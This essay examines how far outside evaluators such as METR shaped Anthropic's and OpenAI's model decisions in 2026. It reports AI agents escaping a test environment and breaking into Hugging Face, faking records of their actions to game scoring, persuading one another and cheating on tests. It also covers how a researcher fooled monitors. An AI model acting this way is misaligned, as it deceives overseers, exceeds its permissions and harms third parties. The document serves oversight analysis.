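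METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad goals from the company's alignment assessment. One reason was that the model might recognize when it was being tested, the problem that had kept Apollo from reaching a conclusion. Another was that METR had caught the model cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

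In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if customers had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This was sensible evidence to use, but a reviewer asked for a verdict before Anthropic released the model on 5 February would not have had it.

METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%. Anthropic could make this change at any time, and it would count as a changed safeguard if METR's advice prompted it. METR didn't say in its next review whether Anthropic had followed the recommendation.

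That review, published in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research in any important field. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the true chance could still have been almost 50%.

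Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers. By May it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR also thought the survey's wording, such as a reference in one table to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", might lead staff to understate the model's abilities.

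METR also objected, more basically, that ruling out full automation of research was not enough to rule out the danger. AI that does the engineering and runs the experiments could speed up progress enormously, even if people still choose the direction of research.

METR (2026) found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research during months of public use. Anthropic was expected to correct the survey count and add the missing word "modest", but METR's four significant objections to the reasoning remained.

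Neither the risk report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

Anthropic could have vetoed either review of Opus 4.6 but did not. METR said it wanted to eliminate this veto in future agreements. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and in May Anthropic redacted nothing.

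A report without redactions can still withhold evidence from the public. Anthropic left much of the supporting material for the automated research section out of the risk report, an omission readers may not notice as they would a redaction. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

### The August 2026 report and its redactions

Anthropic's next risk report covered the period up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since customers may never get Model 2, the important decision is whether and how Anthropic's own staff may use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the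 company reviews models before deploying them internally.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report. METR instead reviewed it by agreement with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms, and METR has since gained far wider access.

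METR examined automated research in much more depth. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research. In May, it had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

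In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

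METR could publish these conclusions but not most of its reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms printed at the top of both November documents mention no veto, and they gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

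Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

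That is a good argument for keeping the methods secret, but the secrecy leaves the public less able to check METR's conclusions than in October 2025, when the redactions were small and readers could follow most of its reasoning. METR does now have more freedom to state those conclusions.

Anthropic's consent to publication is also not strong evidence that it would allow a damaging finding to be published. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors might well welcome news of faster progress. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its safety framework, along with new safety and security measures. A measure that addresses a specific METR finding would be better evidence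 of influence than anything in the earlier reviews.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Early in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher had access to internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving model trying to get past the monitoring. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration, which was separate from METR's larger risk assessment.

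The researcher found several new weaknesses and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

Reviewers can read about a monitoring system in a risk report and ask how many sessions it covers, but attacking the system shows whether it works. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to argue that a misaligned model could do little damage.

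METR announced the work on 26 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale. METR did not say in the announcement or in its progress report which weaknesses Anthropic fixed. If Anthropic fixed any because of the findings, the placement would belong in the second grade, a changed safeguard, but this would not show that the placement affected a release. METR published some of the findings only in May, in its assessment of four companies.

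### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that by late 2025, METR wanted to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the industry. Reviews tied to a launch miss models that a company uses internally for months or never sells. In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

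METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
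4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

The companies could comment on the draft assessment, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve it. This made METR more independent than it was when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in the same months, because Anthropic still held a veto over those reviews.

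METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR based its view of motive mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

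A company could withdraw from the assessment without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's opinion of it and then withdraw. Readers can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company started and left.

The option to withdraw probably made it easier to recruit companies for an untested process, and even a company that left would have learned something from its private report. But it also gave every participant leverage over METR, because METR could have lost much of its evidence if one company left. A public list of companies that joined and later withdrew would reduce that leverage, though some companies might then refuse to join.

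The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

The report is of limited use for judging a particular release because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and designed the assessment to follow a regular schedule rather than product launches. The assessment gets the lowest grade because METR, in its account of the pilot, doesn't credit it with changing a model, safeguard or launch. It is useful for later decisions because it examined models while companies were using them internally, when a warning could still come before a release. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

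### The price of good relations

METR admits in a footnote to the report that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected the pilot. That need was one reason for the silent exit, and it influenced smaller judgement calls, such as how readily METR pushed back on redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

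METR stands by its conclusions. It argues that the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. It wants future assessments to follow clearer disclosure standards. METR also deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, since readers would otherwise have had little way of knowing about them.

Even so, the defence is incomplete, because METR describes leaving out weak and marginal claims that were unflattering but doesn't say whether it was equally strict with weak claims that made a company look good. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editing if the same standard applies to both kinds. If it didn't, the report makes the companies look somewhat better than it should, even if every sentence in it is correct. Readers can't judge the size of the effect without seeing what METR removed.

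One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That describes the voluntary system well, because a company that loses METR can hire another evaluator or publish its own assessment, but METR can't study an unreleased model unless the company that owns it grants access.

### METR's money

Donations fund METR, which announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. According to METR's *Featured Research*, its rule against payment covers its reviews for Anthropic, the Frontier Risk Report, its tests of new models and the three-week placement. But METR also relies on the companies' access and free tokens for its own research and engineering, so a company that broke off relations could disrupt that work as well as an evaluation.

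Because METR refuses payment, it does not need to satisfy a client to cover its salaries, but the rule does little to reduce its dependence on companies for access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

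The point about authority is correct. The charge that METR isn't meaningfully independent is harder to settle. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to write either. But in both cases METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. It has not yet had to tell a company that gives it access that a model is too dangerous to use, which would be a harder test of its independence.

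## The Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's decisions after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

The investigation let METR examine something models had already done, whereas its reviews for Anthropic had mostly dealt with what models might do. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them. OpenAI was still investigating, so the three could ask for evidence while its staff were collecting it.

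### Two days that became six

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the team worked. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent had reasoned and done, and about 150,000 entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used to coordinate. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries from the board.

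In a first draft submitted on 1 August, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it was unsure how OpenAI had put the data together and how much was missing. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to continue without it as long as the report described the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble, and invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

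On the second visit, the team measured how much it was missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and matched six. In its second draft, on 7 August, the team therefore warned that it had seen only a minority of the relevant activity and might have missed important events.

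OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and got roughly 30%. It then collected a more complete set of transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. Staff had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This time they ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which left less room for judgement about what mattered. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. When it repeated its own test, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

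The extra visits changed the findings, because the team did not learn until the third that agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The examples it found were small experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scoring of their test, not people. Still, the faking matters a lot to anyone who investigates an incident by reading transcripts.

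According to METR, OpenAI arranged the third visit to address the gaps the team had described in its second draft. The team therefore clearly affected how much evidence OpenAI gathered and showed it. The team could not demand the data, but it could write that the data was missing, and OpenAI would then have had to publish its own account next to an outside report containing that warning.

### What OpenAI allowed

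OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The team could examine which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six closely match questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents.

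Three of METR's proposed questions did not make it into the agreement:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

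METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 over the six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read, so the team had AI agents search them. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could publicly describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report to the company quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the others. According to the public version's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

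This was more freedom than suppliers get under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require written approval to publish anything. But almost all the evidence was non-public, so a right to redact non-public information could in principle have covered most of the report. OpenAI also gave feedback on the drafts beyond redactions, and the authors responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't compare the drafts to see how much these changes mattered.

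The authors write in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

METR had made a similar admission about its assessment of four companies in May, and had given an example of what it left out. This time the investigators give no examples, so readers know that the pressure had some effect but not which passages it affected. The worry is reasonable. OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, and a report that embarrassed the company for little reason might have persuaded other developers to keep their incidents private. But if investigators soften a report to protect future access, the public learns less from each investigation, even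 though more of them take place.

### Praise and objections

The authors praise the access they got, calling OpenAI "very forthcoming" and writing that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. They received more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI told them were unredacted, and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers during a very busy period.

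Online critics of the report thought a team of three was too small and the seven questions too narrow. Some did not consider the work independent, because OpenAI could cut text from the report, supplied the computing and would decide whether to invite the same people again. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one. Others replied that OpenAI had brought the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

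The team also drew criticism for relying mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR concedes that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them. The other roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. The team couldn't run experiments on that model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, including, OpenAI says, for its own researchers.

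The complaint about scope is the strongest of these. OpenAI discloses in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents in the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But anyone deciding whether to trust the company with a stronger model probably most needs to know why these warnings did not prevent the attack, and the outsiders had no mandate to ask. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims.

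The complaint about editorial control is harder to judge, because the published report partly differs from OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a "primary driver" of the incident, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scoring system. The outside team concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it.

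The team also reported that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. It searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions to the agents. The outside team did not print them either, but it established that they told each agent to use one specified weakness and nothing else. OpenAI allowed the team to publish these findings even though they were unflattering to the company.

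### What OpenAI decided, and whom it credited

OpenAI made several costly decisions in the ten weeks after it discovered the attack. The last column of the table gives the company's stated reason for each or, for September, the reason news agencies reported.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the discovery | Stops research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
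| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model, Astra | Internal tests and "expert assessments" |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The incident and early evidence about Astra |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report and a plan of action | Its own investigation, which outside findings "informed" |
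| 28 August | Restarts a large training run | New requirements for training environments |
| By 25 September | Pauses further work with its most capable models | Its agents' behaviour |
| 28 September (press report) | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |

OpenAI dates the first step to immediately after the incident, so it probably came before the outside team arrived on 29 July. The source of the second step is less clear. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions OpenAI's internal evaluations first and then the expert assessments, without naming the experts or saying whether they worked for OpenAI. If some were outsiders, they helped OpenAI reach a conclusion that tightened the rules for Astra, but nobody could trace that influence to a person or a finding.

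The August pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff used the two weeks to strengthen models' training environments, attack those environments and extend their monitoring. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

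OpenAI doesn't mention METR or Redwood in that announcement, but writes that it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. It gives no dates for the pause. The past tense suggests that the two weeks were over by 18 August, in which case the pause would have begun by about 4 August. The outside team submitted its first draft on 1 August, so OpenAI may have stopped training before or after reading it. Even if the draft came first, the team had just told OpenAI that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. The draft would therefore have been a weak reason to halt expensive work, and OpenAI already had the incident itself as a reason.

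OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the outsiders' assessment "informed its own analysis". This is the most direct credit they get, and it concerns OpenAI's understanding of the incident, not a safeguard or a release. OpenAI separately hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. If CrowdStrike identified some of the changes that OpenAI made, its work would reach the second grade, a changed safeguard, but OpenAI doesn't attribute a particular change to the advisers.

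The METR and Redwood investigation gets the lowest grade, "no recorded effect". The agreement excluded remedies, so the team gave OpenAI no recommendations to follow. Some of OpenAI's measures fit the findings. For example, METR and Redwood documented agents persuading one another to take risks, and OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But OpenAI's staff had also read the agents' messages and could easily have drawn the same lesson.

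On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest run to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Two days later it restarted a large run, evidently the same one, after adding new requirements for training environments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. That account does not attribute the restart to any outside evaluator. The new requirements are the only reason on record, though the timing might suggest that OpenAI had been waiting for the outside report. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following week.

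### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI announced another pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference" in which its most capable models could use tools. News agencies gave different reasons for it. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

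Both explanations concern what OpenAI's agents did rather than what an evaluator found. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, so the company itself would decide when to resume. The escape came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat of the earlier incident. METR and Redwood had not been allowed to assess that plan, though an outside review might have caught the weakness.

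On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported safety finding that stopped the release came from OpenAI's own tests, so no outside evaluator earns the third grade for it.

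AISI's finding about unsanctioned attacks by the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day and concerns a similar fault. But AISI had tested a different model, and nobody has reported that its results influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether any outsider tested GPT-6.1 Astra before that decision, or whether an outsider's finding about the earlier model prompted OpenAI's internal tests.

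## Anthropic gives METR employee-level access

The attack on Hugging Face helped convince Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, that AI developers should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better than OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He was not calling for a halt to training.

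Amodei proposed three steps, the first of which a company could take without waiting for competitors or governments. In that step, each frontier developer would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR. The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, 12 September.

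Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), took this as an admission that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is. METR's earlier reviews had the same weakness because they relied mostly on what Anthropic handed over. Embedded evaluators could instead check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also expected companies to agree more easily on common standards if evaluators could verify that everyone followed them.

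### The dispute over publication

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

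The companies were afraid that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competitors. But the information a company most wants to protect can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, Anthropic redacted from its 2025 sabotage report how much computing power went into Claude Opus 4.

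Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

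Both replies are consistent with the story. Anthropic was describing its "current conversations", so it may have changed its position only days earlier. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could let it remove most of a report, as it could have in the Hugging Face investigation.

It isn't clear why Anthropic gave way. The talks had already shifted before Reuters published its story, in the week of 12 October, although the company may have known that reporters were asking. Evaluators could also hold Amodei to his public promise. According to a TechCrunch count relayed in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026), a new incident of AI agents exceeding their instructions had become public about every two weeks since late August, which added to the pressure for independent checks.

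### What METR can see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The exceptions are customer data, information covered by lawyer-client privilege, and model architecture (the design of the neural network itself).

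The first two exceptions probably don't hinder METR much, but the third could. Some architectures would let a model do more of its reasoning in internal activity that people can't read as text. Anthropic's monitoring would then catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know the architecture might not realise it. Reports differ on how much of the architecture is withheld. An early version of the Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions only "certain model architecture details", while a fuller version, also on CNA, lists model architecture without qualification.

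METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms are an improvement on those of METR's earlier reviews. Anthropic still held a veto over the review METR published on 20 October, five days after the announcement. The right to criticise redactions also goes further than OpenAI's stated practice of letting evaluators disclose that major redactions exist. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, readers have a reason to doubt Anthropic on that point, which gives the company a reason not to hide things without good cause.

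How much the public learns will depend on the categories. According to Infobae, Anthropic also said it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If those details fall within the categories, METR could lose much of its evidence about how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a study of that subject. METR began the study in August, before the new arrangement, so the same categories may not have applied.

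Anthropic addressed the fear of leaks by limiting the arrangement to a small group working under enforceable agreements. Other METR employees are excluded from the work. This separation presumably makes it easier for METR to work inside OpenAI too, where it became an embedded evaluator in November. But the six can't show confidential evidence to METR colleagues outside the group to check whether they have misread it.

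### The three tiers

Anthropic is building a system of three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can criticise publicly | None |
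| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish. That is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's position, because SecureBio had worked with Anthropic before and still needed approval. Extra caution makes sense in this field, since a careless detail could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could redact such details without having to approve the conclusions.

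The tiers also give an evaluator a reason to be gentle in its first report, because Anthropic approves that report and then decides whether the evaluator deserves more access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This incentive can affect a report even if Anthropic never asks for a change.

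Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models:

- the expertise to analyse a model and to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned
- financial and operational independence from the developer
- enough access, including to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

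A first-tier evaluator cannot meet the last condition, because it needs Anthropic's permission. METR comes much closer to meeting all four conditions, though it still depends on Anthropic for access.

### Faculty and its paying client

Before the METR announcement, Anthropic had said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic planned for Faculty to run model evaluations, attack the models as an adversary would, and assess whether they behave as intended. In September, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

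On 15 October, Anthropic said all its evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. CNA and Infobae don't report Faculty's tier. It is most likely the first, since Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from new firms.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, while the nonprofits Anthropic was discussing pilot projects with would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, therefore has commercial reasons well beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In an open letter, evaluators asked for a ban on this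 kind of outside business with the developer.

Faculty's CEO, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports, and called independence and transparency "critical". Faculty starts from a weak position by that standard, and it also appears to fall short of Anthropic's own condition of financial independence. If they published a damaging report, METR would risk losing its access, while Faculty would risk losing its access and its fee, and might also endanger its parent's partnership.

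Faculty could still be very useful to Anthropic. A large consultancy can probably assign more people to a job than a nonprofit can, and a paid tester has a strong incentive to find the flaws its client wants found. But a favourable report from Faculty would give the public weaker evidence than the same report from METR, although a critical one would be unusually convincing, provided that Anthropic approved its publication.

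### What the terms mean for a release

In his September essay, Amodei wanted evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time over safety. Read literally, this would require an outside check before each launch. Neither CNA nor Infobae reports such a check in the October arrangement. They don't mention any guarantee that METR will see every model before customers do, attend the meetings where Anthropic's leaders decide on a release, or be able to delay a release.

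They also report no route by which METR could take a concern to Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but that power doesn't let an evaluator approach the Trust on its own initiative.

METR will probably see important models early anyway. If the six have the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, they should be able to follow a model during training. METR had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and published a summary on 22 September. The summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, and METR warned that it did not assess whether the model keeps to its intended goals. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide, but METR approved the final text.

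If METR discovered a week before a launch that a safeguard didn't work, it could tell the staff responsible. They would probably take METR more seriously than OpenAI took Nathan Labenz, because METR could show them the evidence from their own systems. If Anthropic launched anyway, METR could publish its disagreement without asking permission. Anthropic would have to consider that embarrassment before deciding whether to launch, so METR has some leverage even without a formal role.

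This leverage depends on how quickly METR can publish. CNA and Infobae don't report any deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions, or whether it can redact facts about unannounced models. If it can, METR might be unable to warn the public about a particular model until after the launch. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers guarantee timely publication and private interviews with staff. CNA doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to either.

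METR's new position therefore does not give it the power to block a release, the fourth grade of influence. The position could still give METR time to persuade Anthropic to fix a safeguard or postpone a launch, which would be influence of the second or third grade.

### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He welcomed the arrangement but thought employee-level access would give the six as much to read as employees have, including internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, while they also had to design their own evaluations. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up, and to miss things. In his experience auditing large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the client then treats this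 as assurance about everything else.

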